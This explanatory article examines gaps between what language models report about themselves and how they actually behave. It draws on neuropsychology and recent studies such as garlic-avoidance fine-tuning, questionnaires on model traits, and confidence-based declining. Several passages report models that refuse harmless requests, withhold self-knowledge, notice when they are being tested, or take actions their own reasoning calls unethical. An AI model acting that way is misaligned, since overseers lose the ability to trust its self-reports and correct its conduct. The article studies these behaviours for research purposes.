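# Dissociations between reporting and using self-knowledge in language models

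## What counts as reporting a fact about oneself, and what counts as using it?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions about themselves, such as who built them, whether they are good at chemistry or how they would respond to an insult. Researchers who study self-knowledge in these models compare the answers with how the models behave when they aren't being asked about themselves. The two often disagree. A model can state a fact about itself without acting on it, or act in line with a fact that it fails to state.

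A researcher can train a model to leave garlic out of its cooking by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, in this case recipes without garlic. The researcher can then ask the model which ingredients it avoids, or ask it for spaghetti aglio e olio, a dish named after its garlic, and read the list of ingredients. Both requests test for the same fact, that the model avoids garlic. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, ran a similar experiment with garlic and four other ingredients.

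A self-fact is a fact about what the model is, how it tends to behave, what it can do, or the situation it is in. The model reports a self-fact when it answers a question about it. It uses a self-fact when its choice or output on some other task depends on that fact, even though the task includes no question about it. Here the self-fact is that the model was trained to avoid garlic, and the tests for reporting and use have four possible combinations of results.

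| | The recipe leaves garlic out | The recipe contains garlic |
|---|---|---|
| **The model says it avoids garlic** | Reports and uses | Reports only |
| **The model does not say so** | Uses only | Neither |

The mismatches are report without use (top right) and use without report (bottom left). Each is a dissociation, a term from neuropsychology for a case in which one of two abilities fails or changes while the other does not. A double dissociation is a pair of such cases that run in opposite directions. Agreement between the tests does not prove self-knowledge, since a model can guess correctly about itself from training data about AI assistants in general.

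### Kinds of self-fact

Some facts about oneself concern identity, such as which model this is, who made it, and what "I" refers to when the model writes it. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained models on definitions of what "I" refers to and which operations that referent survives, then examined whether the models' choices matched those definitions.

Other facts concern learned dispositions, such as avoiding garlic or tending to give up a correct answer because the user objects. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured behaviors including this last one and then asked models to predict them.

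Dispositions are a difficult case because a model's behavior determines whether its claims about them are true. If the garlic model says "I avoid garlic" but cooks with garlic, the claim is false, and the only fact it could have reported without using is the one about its training. If it writes a recipe without garlic, that may show only the habit, since a system can behave consistently without representing its own tendencies. For a stricter test, a researcher could let the model choose between writing a recipe for garlic bread and handing the request to another model. If it reliably handed off the garlic dishes and kept the rest, that would suggest some knowledge of its own tendency, beyond a reluctance to write the word "garlic".

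The gap between having a fact about oneself and using it is easier to see when the fact concerns abilities or confidence. For example, the fact might be that the model will probably get a question wrong. The model reports this fact by giving a low estimate of its chances, and uses it by declining to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examines this kind of decision.

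The last kind of fact is about the model's present situation, such as whether it is talking to a customer or taking a safety test. *Taken out of context* (2023) uses the term situational awareness for a model's knowledge of how developers build, test and deploy models like it, provided the model also knows that this knowledge applies to itself.

### Where report ends and use begins

Both tests produce text. The list of avoided ingredients is text and so is the recipe, and even an agent, a model that can operate software tools, acts by writing out commands. The task, rather than the form of the output, determines whether the model is reporting a fact about itself or using it. A correct answer to "what do you avoid?" has to state the fact, whereas a recipe reflects it only by leaving those ingredients out.

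By this standard, an answer to "what would you do?" is a report, even though the question is about action. Blandfort and Pawar ask a model how often it would drop a correct answer under pushback in a given exam subject. Separately, they give the model the exam questions, push back on its answers, and count how often it drops a correct one. The model's estimate is a report of its behavior, which the count measures directly.

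A choice in a described scenario lies between the two. Each test in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* is a single message that sets out a concrete situation and asks the model to pick one of several labeled options, with a brief justification. The message does not ask for a self-fact, so the pick is no report. But nothing follows from the pick. No file changes and no command runs, and the model may be treating the whole thing as a quiz about what a good assistant would choose. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) goes a step further toward use, with pairs of matched prompts: one asks the model to judge an action as an outside observer, the other puts it in the position of the agent and logs a discrete action. (What the model judges there is right and wrong, which is not a self-fact, but the same design would serve for one.)

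*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites psychological work in which people's answers to hypothetical moral problems differed more from their actual conduct when the problems gave less context. If models are similar, a richly described scenario should predict their actions better than a bare questionnaire item, though this extrapolates from humans.

It is also easy to mistake reporting for use. Agarwal measures compliance by asking the model which ingredients it would include if someone asked it to cook a dish, but later counts a nearly identical question, about what it would personally use, as self-report. Both questions ask what the model would do, so both test reporting. Agarwal also tried simply instructing the model to write a recipe, which tests use.

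A language model reads the whole conversation so far each time it writes. If the conversation still includes its report when the behavioral task begins, the model may simply be staying consistent with what it wrote. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) deliberately starts with this setup because any link between report and behavior is most likely to appear there. Agreement in this setup does not show that both came from a stored self-fact. Showing that requires running the two tests in separate conversations.

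### What a failed report can mean

Suppose a researcher asks the garlic model what it avoids, and it answers that it avoids nothing. The model may not know that it avoids garlic, because training changed which words it writes without giving it any knowledge it could use to answer. It may have the knowledge in a form that this question does not elicit. Agarwal favors that explanation for a model that did badly at listing its banned ingredients and better at saying what it would put in a dish, although the paper's figures for what the model said it would put in a dish are hard to reconcile with its figures for compliance. The model may also know the answer and withhold it. Or it may falsely believe, for example, that it is an ordinary assistant that cooks with everything.

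These possibilities should produce different patterns of answers. If the model doesn't know the fact, it should give scattered answers or a stock reply. If it knows the fact but one question fails to elicit it, another wording should. If it is withholding the fact, it should be more likely to reveal it when the consequences of admitting it are milder. If it has a false belief, it should repeat the same error.

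Blandfort and Pawar's results on caving to pushback show how hard it is in practice to tell ignorance, withholding and false belief apart. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B reported a rate of zero percent for every exam subject, while its measured rate varied by subject. All three explanations fit that report equally well. To test for withholding, Blandfort and Pawar used a list experiment, a survey technique for embarrassing topics. Respondents say only how many statements on a list are true, not which ones, and the researcher compares the counts for lists with and without the sensitive statement. The experiment found no sign of withholding, although it had the statistical power to detect an effect. This is evidence against a model that has the information but withholds it when asked directly. It is weaker evidence against a model whose training suppresses the admission in every form, since such a model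 would get the count wrong too. Some other self-assessments of the same behavior were systematically inverted, which looks more like false belief, because ignorance should not reliably produce errors in the same direction.

Rewording the question will not always settle the matter, so researchers also work on the model's internals. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and its activations are the numbers it computes with those weights as it processes a text. An adapter (commonly a LoRA) is a small set of added weights that changes the model's behavior while the original weights stay fixed. Agarwal trained the cooking habit into an adapter.

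A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations. If a probe can predict which ingredients a recipe will lack, that suggests the activations carry this information, regardless of what the model reports about itself. But the probe may instead be detecting something correlated with the property. In Agarwal's example, a Scandinavian salmon dish contains no soy sauce whether or not anyone has trained the model to avoid it, so a probe could score well by recognizing the cuisine.

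Steering changes a model's activations, whereas a probe only reads them. The researcher adds a chosen direction, which is a fixed pattern of numbers, to the activations and checks how the output changes. If this changes the report but not the recipe, that would suggest the two depend on different things inside the model.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can both read and edit this reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) alters either the reasoning text or the activations of an agent in a small grid world, to test whether its choice of action changes. A remark that a model makes about itself in its reasoning is not strictly a report, since nobody asked for it. But it is the closest thing to a report when asking would reveal what is being studied, such as whether a model notices that it is in a test.

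### Failed use, and two older distinctions

Failed use can also be interpreted in several ways. The model may not know the fact. It may know the fact about some model without knowing that it is that model. *Taken out of context* illustrates this with Brad Pitt reading a newspaper story about himself without realizing that he is its subject. Or the model may know that the fact applies to it but give something else more weight. *Principled Under Pressure* points to cases in which leading models acknowledged in their own reasoning that an action was an ethical violation and took it anyway.

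In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) imagines a chess player who has memorized every maxim a strong player could teach him and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly. He may not think of the right maxim when he needs it, may not see that it fits the position, or may not be able to work out how to follow it.

Ryle used a regress argument to conclude that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is so. If applying a maxim required knowing a further truth about how to apply it, then applying that truth would require knowing another, and so on without end. A pupil who cannot see that a conclusion follows gets no help from the extra premise that it does. As Ryle puts it, "The dull reasoner is not ignorant; he is inefficient." Conversely, a sharp pupil may argue well without ever having heard of formal logic.

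Ryle objected to saying that such a pupil knows the logicians' formulas "implicitly", and his objection applies directly to use without report. On his view, to say that the garlic model implicitly knows that it avoids garlic is to invent a hidden statement to explain a performance that needs none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, Ryle's position was the received one for a long time. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson reopened the debate in 2001 with an opposing "intellectualist" account, on which knowing how is a form of knowing that. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, describes their account as highly contested. A garlic-free recipe therefore cannot by itself show that the model has self-knowledge it cannot put into words.

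Psychologists drew a related distinction about how people manage their own memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide cognition into an object level, which does the learning and remembering, and a meta-level, which keeps a model of what the object level is doing. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and control is the flow back down, which starts, continues or stops an activity. They hold that monitoring is logically independent of control, even if not always psychologically so. Researchers typically measure monitoring through what people say about their own memory and control through some other outcome, such as how long they study an item, which makes the distinction very nearly the same as the one between report and use.

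Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which students had to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, and then recalled 49 percent. The students may have misjudged what they had learned, or judged it correctly and stopped studying anyway, and the recall score alone cannot show which happened. Nelson and Narens therefore treat an introspective report as data to be explained, much as a specialist in optics studies a telescope's distortions as well as its valid output. Conway-Smith (2026), in *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, brings their distinction closer to Ryle's by separating propositional knowledge about one's own thinking from the non-verbal knowledge that lets a person regulate that thinking, often without conscious access.

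Work on language models has adopted the distinction between monitoring and control. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) lists accurately estimating one's chances of success under monitoring and correcting errors under control. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) asks a model for a self-assessment before it attempts a problem, then passes the answer to a separate control rule that decides whether to stop, try again or combine several attempts. In this setup the surrounding software, rather than the model, uses the self-assessment.

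*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) distinguishes systems that monitor without controlling, systems that control without monitoring, and systems that couple the two. These categories resemble the table of four outcomes, but control without monitoring differs from use without report. In the *Battery*, control without monitoring means a blanket policy, such as declining to answer regardless of whether the answer would have been right. In use without report, a model might decline the questions it would get wrong and answer the rest. To do that, it must use some information about its own accuracy, or at least about the difficulty of the questions, whatever it says when asked how sure it is. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* concludes that externally observable confidence measures are noisy and partial readouts of the internal states involved in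 declining.

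## What can be inferred when one ability fails and another survives?

Neuropsychologists infer how the undamaged mind is organized from which abilities people lose and keep after brain damage. If a patient loses one ability and keeps another, the two may depend on different mental processes. Researchers reason the same way when they conclude that a language model has knowledge about itself that it can't report, or that its reports have no connection to its behavior. This inference is weaker than it looks, and neuropsychologists and psychologists had identified most of its weaknesses before today's language models existed.

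### Single and double dissociation

A single dissociation, in which a patient fails task A and passes task B, is weak evidence that the patient has lost something specific to A, because A may just be harder. If A needs a lot of attention and B only a little, damage that slightly reduces attention will make the patient fail A but still pass B. The same could be true of the model trained to avoid garlic and four other ingredients. To report its habit fully, it has to name all five, whereas a recipe for almost any dessert will leave out garlic anyway.

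If a patient fails task A but passes task B, A may just be the harder task. A second patient who passes A but fails B answers this objection, because if A were just harder, that patient could not pass it while failing the easier task. This pattern across two patients is the classical double dissociation. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, trace the idea to the French physician Bouillaud, who wrote in 1825 that two activities are functionally separate if each can break down without the other. They credit the first clear working definition of a double dissociation to Hans-Lukas Teuber in 1955.

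In his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*, Tim Shallice showed that this reasoning can still mislead when "pass" and "fail" are matters of degree. Bates and colleagues illustrate his point with two imaginary patients who differ only in how much they have left of one mental resource: P1 has 75 percent and P2 has 30 percent. On one task, scores fall in proportion to the loss. On another, the first 30 percent of the loss has almost no effect, and then scores drop steeply. P1 therefore does better on the second task than on the first, and P2 shows the opposite pattern. These results look like a double dissociation even though both tasks depend on the same resource.

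P1 outscores P2 on both tasks. If having more of the resource never hurts performance, a patient with less of it can't outscore the other on either task. We therefore have to compare the patients on each task, and each patient must outscore the other on one of them. For language models, it isn't enough to find one model that reports better than it acts and another that acts better than it reports.

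Unreliable tests can also produce false double dissociations, because some patients will score high on one test and low on the other by chance. How unusual a mismatch is also depends on how closely the two scores usually correlate. Bates and colleagues imagine two men, Charlie, who has extreme scores on both measures, and Fred, who is fairly near the average on each. If the measures are unrelated, Charlie is more unusual. If they correlate at 0.90, Fred is, because his scores don't go together the way most people's do, while Charlie's do. Using data from two large groups of patients at a hospital in Rome, Bates and colleagues found that ignoring the correlation can cause researchers to miss many real dissociations, especially between closely related measures. A researcher who tests only a handful of language models has little idea how closely report and use normally agree, and so can't tell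 how unusual any one mismatch is.

### Human cases of each mismatch

The best-known human example of use without report is blindsight. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field. When asked to guess where a light appeared there, they do much better than chance. One explanation is that the information guides their guesses without becoming conscious. Another is that they have very faint vision and don't count it as seeing.

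Amnesia provides more examples. Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, describe patients who do very badly when asked to recall what they have studied, but have much less trouble, or none, with indirect tests of memory such as motor skills. After seeing a name, such patients are also more likely to judge later that it belongs to someone famous. They warn against reading too much into this, because a patient who has forgotten the session in which a tone came before an electric shock may still be able to say that the tone predicts a shock. Likewise, a model that can't say how or when it learned to avoid garlic might still be able to say that it avoids garlic.

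Young children show the opposite mismatch. Zelazo, Frye and Rapus (1996) had three-year-olds sort cards that differed in both color and shape. The children had little trouble with whichever rule came first, but many kept using it after the experimenter switched to the other rule. These children still pointed to the right place when asked where the trucks went in the new game. Some adults with frontal lobe damage can also state the correct rule while breaking it on a related card-sorting test.

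A child with a weak grasp of a new sorting rule could answer a question about it correctly and still sort cards by the old rule, because the question is easier than the sorting. A card with a blue truck on it shows a color as well as a shape, so it invites the old response, while a question about trucks mentions only the shape. Later research supports this explanation. In a simplified version of the task, from which the experimenters had removed every source of conflict they could, children who switched rules successfully still answered questions about the rules faster than children who did not. That would be odd if both groups knew the rules equally well and differed only in whether they could use that knowledge to control their sorting.

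Both halves of a double dissociation have to come from the same two tests of the same knowledge. A blindsight patient and a three-year-old don't form one together, since the first case concerns sight and the second concerns rules for sorting cards.

### Patients' knowledge of themselves

Some patients have lost one kind of knowledge about themselves and kept another. Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom (1996), in *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient*, tested W.J., an 18-year-old who hit her head in a fall during her second term at college. Five days later she could not recall any events from the previous six months. Students without memory loss produced a memory from that period for 96 percent of the cue words the researchers gave them.

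On the same day, W.J. rated how well each of 80 adjectives described her since her arrival at college. Four weeks later, when her memories had returned, she rated herself again. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.74, compared with 0.78 for two women without memory loss. Her first ratings matched her boyfriend's ratings of her as closely as the other women's ratings matched their partners'. She accepted 19 undesirable traits, such as boring, and rejected 8 desirable ones, such as polite, so she had not simply picked flattering words.

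Klein and colleagues also considered whether W.J. had relied on what she remembered of herself from high school. Her ratings of her high-school self correlated at only 0.53 with her later ratings of her college self. This was significantly lower than 0.74, but only on a one-tailed test, which tests for a difference only in the predicted direction. They concede that she may still have drawn partly on older memories that the injury had spared.

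Better evidence comes from K.C., who permanently lost all memory of personal events in a motorcycle accident. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked him to rate his own traits on two occasions, his answers agreed 78 percent of the time, and they agreed with his mother's ratings of him 73 percent of the time. However, a detailed, stable self-description can still be out of date. Seven other people with severe amnesia rated their own personalities consistently over a year, but their caregivers disagreed with the ratings. The patients' ratings were closer to their caregivers' descriptions of them before the injury.

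These dissociations are between two kinds of report, about traits and about events, rather than between report and use. They do show that a person can describe a disposition without remembering any occasion when they displayed it. Klein and colleagues pointed out that finding the opposite, a person who remembers events normally but can't judge their own traits, would be strong further evidence that trait knowledge and event memory are independent. A later patient, J.S., had damage to the medial prefrontal cortex and rated his own traits much less accurately and consistently than healthy adults. But the researchers compared this with his knowledge of other people's traits, which was intact, so his case separates knowledge of oneself from knowledge of others.

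Unawareness of paralysis is a closer human parallel to the tests on language models. Some patients who can't move one side of the body don't know it, a condition called anosognosia. Neuropsychologists distinguish explicit awareness, which a patient states, from implicit awareness, which shows only in behavior. For example, a man with a paralyzed left arm might insist that both arms work. A clinician could hand him a tray, which people with two working arms usually hold at both ends. If he puts his right hand under the middle, he is acting in line with a fact that he denies. If another patient admits to the paralysis but still grabs one end, the two patients together show a double dissociation between stating a fact about oneself and acting on it. As with the garlic-free recipes, though, the first man's grip might be only a habit he has picked up since his stroke.

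### How one signal can produce both mismatches

The simplest alternative to separate knowledge is the single-signal account, in which reports and actions depend on the same internal signal but need different amounts of it. Shanks and St. John treat a version of this as the default hypothesis for human learning. If people perform a task above chance but can't say what they have learned, we should first suspect that the question was a less sensitive test of their knowledge than the task.

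Suppose a model's signal for "I avoid garlic" can have any strength from 0 to 1. The model leaves garlic out of a recipe if the strength is at least 0.4, and reports that it avoids garlic if the strength is at least 0.7. At a strength of 0.5, it leaves garlic out but doesn't report the habit, because the same signal is strong enough to affect the recipe but too weak to produce a report. The two results alone therefore don't show that the model has unconscious knowledge of its habit, separate from the knowledge it can report.

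With these thresholds, any signal strong enough for the report is also strong enough for the recipe, so the model can never report self-knowledge without using it. That changes if models differ in how readily they describe themselves, which could happen if one developer trains a model to be cautious about claims about itself and another trains a model to make them freely.

| | Signal strength | Needed for use | Needed for report | Result |
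|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cautious model** | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Uses only |
| **Talkative model** | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Reports only |

Two models can meet the classical definition of a double dissociation, with one better at reporting self-knowledge and the other better at using it, even if each model relies on a single signal for both. This can happen when one model needs less evidence than the other before it makes a claim about itself. A comparison between two different models is therefore weak evidence that reporting and use draw on separate knowledge, unless the researcher can show that the models have similar reporting thresholds.

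### Reversed association

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that the traditional logic has two flaws. A single process can produce both single and double dissociations, and the logic requires each kind of damage to affect only one process, an assumption they thought most psychologists would reject. They proposed looking instead for a reversed association, a nonmonotonic relation in which, as the score on one task increases, the score on the other rises over some ranges and falls over others.

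Finding a reversal requires at least three conditions. Suppose a researcher tests a model in three states and scores how well it uses self-knowledge and how well it reports it, each from 0 to 1.

| | Use | Report |
|---|---|---|
| **Condition 1** | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Condition 2** | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Condition 3** | 0.7 | 0.4 |

No monotonic relation between the use score and the report score fits all three conditions. Both scores rise from condition 1 to condition 2, which rules out a relation where the report score always falls as the use score rises. From condition 2 to condition 3, the use score rises again, but the report score falls below the 0.6 it would need if it always rose with the use score.

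Suppose that one signal produces both scores, and that each score changes in only one direction as the signal gets stronger. The use scores then imply that the order of the conditions by signal strength is either 1, 2, 3 or 3, 2, 1. In either order, the report scores should keep rising or keep falling. But they are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4 in conditions 1, 2 and 3, so they rise and then fall in both orders, which counts against a single signal.

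*Beyond Existence* (Kadlec and van Rooij) examines what this result depends on. If a stronger signal can only help both tasks, conditions 2 and 3 are enough to rule out a single signal, because one score rises between them while the other falls. The remaining condition matters when a stronger signal might help one task and hurt the other. This could happen with self-knowledge. If training penalizes a model for admitting to a habit, a clearer representation of the habit might make the model less likely to admit to it.

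Dunn and Kirsner claimed that only independent processes can produce a reversed association, but Kadlec and van Rooij found a counterexample. Suppose one process has level p and completely determines a second, which has level −p². If a task score is the sum of the two levels, it equals p − p², which rises from 0.16 at p = 0.2 to 0.25 at p = 0.5, then falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9. The score on a task that depends only on p would rise throughout. The two scores therefore show a reversed association even though the processes are not independent.

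A reversed association does not identify the processes either. Whatever produced condition 3 might have slightly strengthened the model's signal and also made the model more reluctant to talk about itself. Dunn and Kirsner's test would then correctly detect more than one process, but the extra process would be a policy about answering questions, and the model would still have only one piece of knowledge about its habit.

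Convincing reversals are also hard to find. Shanks and St. John knew of only one experiment on unconscious learning that came close. Hayes and Broadbent (1988) had people try to make a simulated person on a computer act friendly. In the first version, the simulated person's attitude depended on what the participant had just entered, and participants could describe the rule. In the second, it depended on the entry before that, and participants described the rule poorly. Changing the rules partway through disrupted performance more in the second version, while having participants also produce random letters or digits disrupted it more in the first. This reversal looked like evidence for two learning systems, but Green and Shanks (1993) could not reproduce it. They suspected that it came from including people who had learned very little before the rules changed.

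### What a double dissociation shows about a network

A further objection comes from computer models of brain damage, and it is especially relevant here because language models are a similar kind of system. A connectionist network is made of simple connected units and learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) studied a network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings. Some damage mainly impaired its reading of concrete words, and other damage mainly affected abstract words. Neuropsychologists would traditionally have explained this pattern in a pair of patients by two separate components, one for each kind of word, but Plaut's network had no such components.

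Damage between the written word and its meaning tended to impair abstract words, while damage to the connections that refine the meaning tended to impair concrete words. But individual cases varied so much that damage in either place could produce either deficit. The network had developed some specialization, although nobody could have identified it from the network's structure. Plaut concluded that single cases are risky evidence, because injuries of the same size can have different effects. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes a stronger claim, based on a network with a single mechanism. It argues that apparent double dissociations are the two tails of a bell curve, so anyone who inspects enough damaged networks will find some at each extreme.

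Researchers on language models can answer part of this objection by repeating the damage many times and reporting all the results, which neuropsychologists can't do with patients. If one kind of intervention reliably impairs reporting a fact more than using it, and another reliably does the opposite, the pattern doesn't come from selecting extreme cases. It would still show only that reporting and using the fact depend on the network in different ways, not that the model stores the fact twice.

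The cognitive scientist Chater also concludes that double dissociations can't serve as a general method for discovering separate modules. But he points out that even a single dissociation can be strong evidence if whole classes of theory can't reproduce it. For example, some people with phonological dyslexia, a reading disorder, can read most familiar words but have trouble with made-up ones, which is hard to explain with certain connectionist models of reading. The equivalent for language models is to specify the single-signal account in enough detail that it rules out some results. With fixed thresholds of 0.4 for use and 0.7 for report, it rules out report without use.

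### Requirements for claiming knowledge without report

Shanks and St. John set two requirements for claiming that people have learned something they can't report. The information criterion requires that the question people are asked be about the information that changed their behavior. The sensitivity criterion requires that the question be able to detect all of the relevant conscious knowledge. In practice, they accept a question that detects this knowledge at least as well as the behavioral test does.

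They apply both to an experiment by Lewicki and colleagues (1987). In each series of seven trials, participants saw a target appear in one quarter of a screen and pressed the matching button. The positions on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 determined the position on trial 7. Over thousands of series, participants got faster at the seventh trial, and they slowed down when the experimenters changed the rule. None could state a rule, or even say which earlier trials mattered.

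However, the participants didn't need the full rule to get faster. If the target was in a certain quarter on trial 6, it was twice as likely to be in two of the quarters on trial 7 as in the other two. Anyone who noticed this would have sped up but received no credit for reporting it, because the experimenters accepted only complete sequences, so the experiment fails the information criterion. It probably fails the sensitivity criterion too, because participants did the task at the screen and keyboard they had learned with, and the interview gave them none of those cues. Shanks and St. John recommend making the two tests as alike as possible, so that only the instructions differ.

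Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, ran a similar experiment on two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini. The models read short passages in which invented nouns formed their plurals in several ways, most commonly with the ending "-ka". They then supplied plurals for new nouns and explained their choices. When five of the nine nouns in the passages took "-ka", GPT-4o used that ending 41.7 percent of the time. When asked to explain, it reported in 6 of 15 runs that there was a regular pattern, but it never correctly named "-ka" as the regular ending.

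This looks like use without report, but it may fail the information criterion. In some runs, GPT-4o said that both "-ka" and "-po" were regular endings. A model following that mistaken rule would use "-ka" for only some of the new nouns, as GPT-4o did. Its explanation might therefore have described its own behavior accurately, even though it was wrong about the language.

In a second experiment, the models saw 24 sentences built from a small artificial grammar and then judged whether new sentences were grammatical. o3-mini rejected almost all of the new sentences. In many runs, its stated reason was that it could not work out a general rule and was rejecting anything that did not exactly match an example. This explanation fails to describe the grammar, but it fits the results well as a report of what the model was doing.

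The same caution applies to facts about the model itself. Suppose that a model trained to avoid five ingredients, including garlic, has actually learned to cook Scandinavian food. If a researcher asks whether it avoids garlic, it may say no, even though its recipes contain none. The researcher would record that the model uses a fact about itself without being able to report it. But the model leaves out garlic because of the cuisine, so it might have answered correctly if asked what kind of food it cooks.

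Questioning people about what they know can also change what they can report. In one experiment that Shanks and St. John describe, people seemed aware of 18 percent of the relationships between stimuli when experimenters questioned them only after learning, and of 77 percent when experimenters also questioned them during learning. This is another reason to use separate conversations to test a language model's ability to report self-knowledge and its ability to use it.

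### Double dissociations in a language model

The counterpart of a brain lesion in a language model is an intervention such as fine-tuning, steering, or ablation (switching off or replacing part of the model's internal activity). Researchers can compare the altered model with the same model before the intervention. Neuropsychologists rarely have this advantage. They could compare W.J. with herself only because her memory came back, and nobody had tested K.C.'s knowledge of his traits before his accident.

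To show a double dissociation, a researcher needs two interventions and has to run both tests after each one. The scores in this example are invented.

| | Report | Use |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **After intervention X** | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| **After intervention Y** | 0.70 | 0.35 |

If the researcher had measured only reporting after X and only use after Y, the large drops would be consistent with each intervention damaging the model in general. The other two scores show that this didn't happen, because X leaves the model worse than Y at reporting but better at using self-knowledge. With the original model as a third condition, the results also contain a reversed association: both scores fall from the original to X, but from X to Y reporting rises while use falls. These conclusions require each difference to be larger than chance would produce, including the small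 drop in use from 0.80 to 0.70.

The choice of intervention affects what the researcher can conclude. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) explain in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that setting a component's activations to zero can harm performance even if the component is unimportant, because zeros are unusual values and may cause the rest of the network to malfunction. Replacing the activations with their average does less harm. Substituting the component's activations from a different input avoids the problem, since the network could have produced those values itself. A drop in performance shows at most that a component is necessary for the task, not that it is sufficient or that the researcher has found everything involved.

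Hanna and colleagues therefore looked for circuits, small parts of a model that can do a task even with everything else disabled. They compared circuits for grammar-like tasks with circuits for tasks such as reasoning and recalling facts, using 10 tasks and 5 models. The circuits for the two groups shared few of their parts, but so did the circuits for different grammar-like tasks, so there was no single "grammar" mechanism. The two groups did separate when they tested whether one circuit could perform another's task. Researchers who say that reporting and using self-knowledge have separate mechanisms should specify what they mean by "separate", because the answer can depend on the measure.

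Researchers can also repeat a lesion in a language model as often as needed to meet Plaut's objection. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the weights of LLaVA 1.6, a model that can name pictures, and repeated each condition with 50 random seeds. They compared its errors with those of 88 people who had language problems after a stroke. Because the model has no stage at which it assembles the sounds of a word, they predicted before looking at the patients' data that two kinds of sound-related error would not match. For those two, there was no significant correlation between which pictures caused trouble for the model and which did for the patients (0.11 and 0.08). For the other six categories of response, the correlations were modest but reliable, from 0.32 to 0.50. Plaut recommended this kind of reasoning,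 in which researchers use a specific theory of how the system works to predict which abilities should fail together.

Fine-tuning makes interpretation harder because it can change both what a model represents and how readily the model reports it. Suppose that after fine-tuning, the garlic model still leaves out garlic but no longer reports avoiding it. The researcher could ask about other self-facts unrelated to the fine-tuning. If the model has stopped reporting those too, its threshold for describing itself has probably risen. The researcher could also describe another assistant's recipes and ask what that assistant avoids, as J.S.'s examiners asked him about other people. If the model fails this test too, it has probably lost a general ability to describe cooking habits, including its own.

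## Do models behave as they say they do?

Most studies of this question give a model a questionnaire about its traits or values, set it tasks where these should matter, and check whether the results match. They usually match poorly. If a model calls itself cautious and then behaves recklessly, its description is false, so the mismatch does not show that the model knew what it was like and failed to act on that knowledge.

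### Personality questionnaires

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models two questionnaires that psychologists use with people, one on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and one on self-regulation. The models also did tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, they decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, with gains for good cards and losses for bad ones. Other tasks measured implicit social bias, whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy, and whether it changed its answer to a moral dilemma after reading that the user disagreed.

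In people, these traits predict behavior to some extent; extraverts, for example, take more risks. In the models, only about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Qwen3 235B was the only model clearly above chance, at 82 percent. Prompting models to adopt an agreeable persona sharply raised their agreeableness scores but had almost no effect on how often they gave in to the user.

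This shows that the links between traits and task behavior seen in humans don't carry over to these models. It is weaker evidence that the models described themselves wrongly, because a model could be warm and cooperative in most conversations, and so deserve a high agreeableness score, without ever changing its mind about a moral dilemma.

### Questionnaires written for language models

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tried to remove this problem by replacing the human traits. The questionnaire has 300 items about behaviors on which language models are known to differ, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Their answers grouped into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and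 verbosity. The models described themselves very consistently across runs.

To measure behavior, Contreras collected 2,500 responses to 20 ordinary user prompts, and 151 people rated 300 of the responses for the same five traits. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and these ratings was 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Noise in the ratings doesn't explain the low correlation, because an accurate self-description could still have reached a correlation of 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait.

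The result for guardedness is the most informative, because people rated this trait most reliably. The correlation between their ratings and the models' self-descriptions was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded. Verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40, although with only 25 models the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Models that called themselves verbose also did not reliably write longer responses. Contreras suggests that the trait has more to do with unrequested additions than with length.

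Contreras also had three language models rate all the responses. For responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with these ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. The difference was barely statistically significant, in a single test with no correction for the number of traits. If the difference is real, a researcher who checked self-reports only against other language models' ratings would judge them much more accurate than one who used people's ratings.

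All these correlations compare models with each other, so a model's self-rating has to place it correctly relative to the other 24. But a model has no obvious access to information about how the others use a five-point scale. Two equally guarded models may give themselves different ratings, and two models may require different amounts of evidence before they claim a habit.

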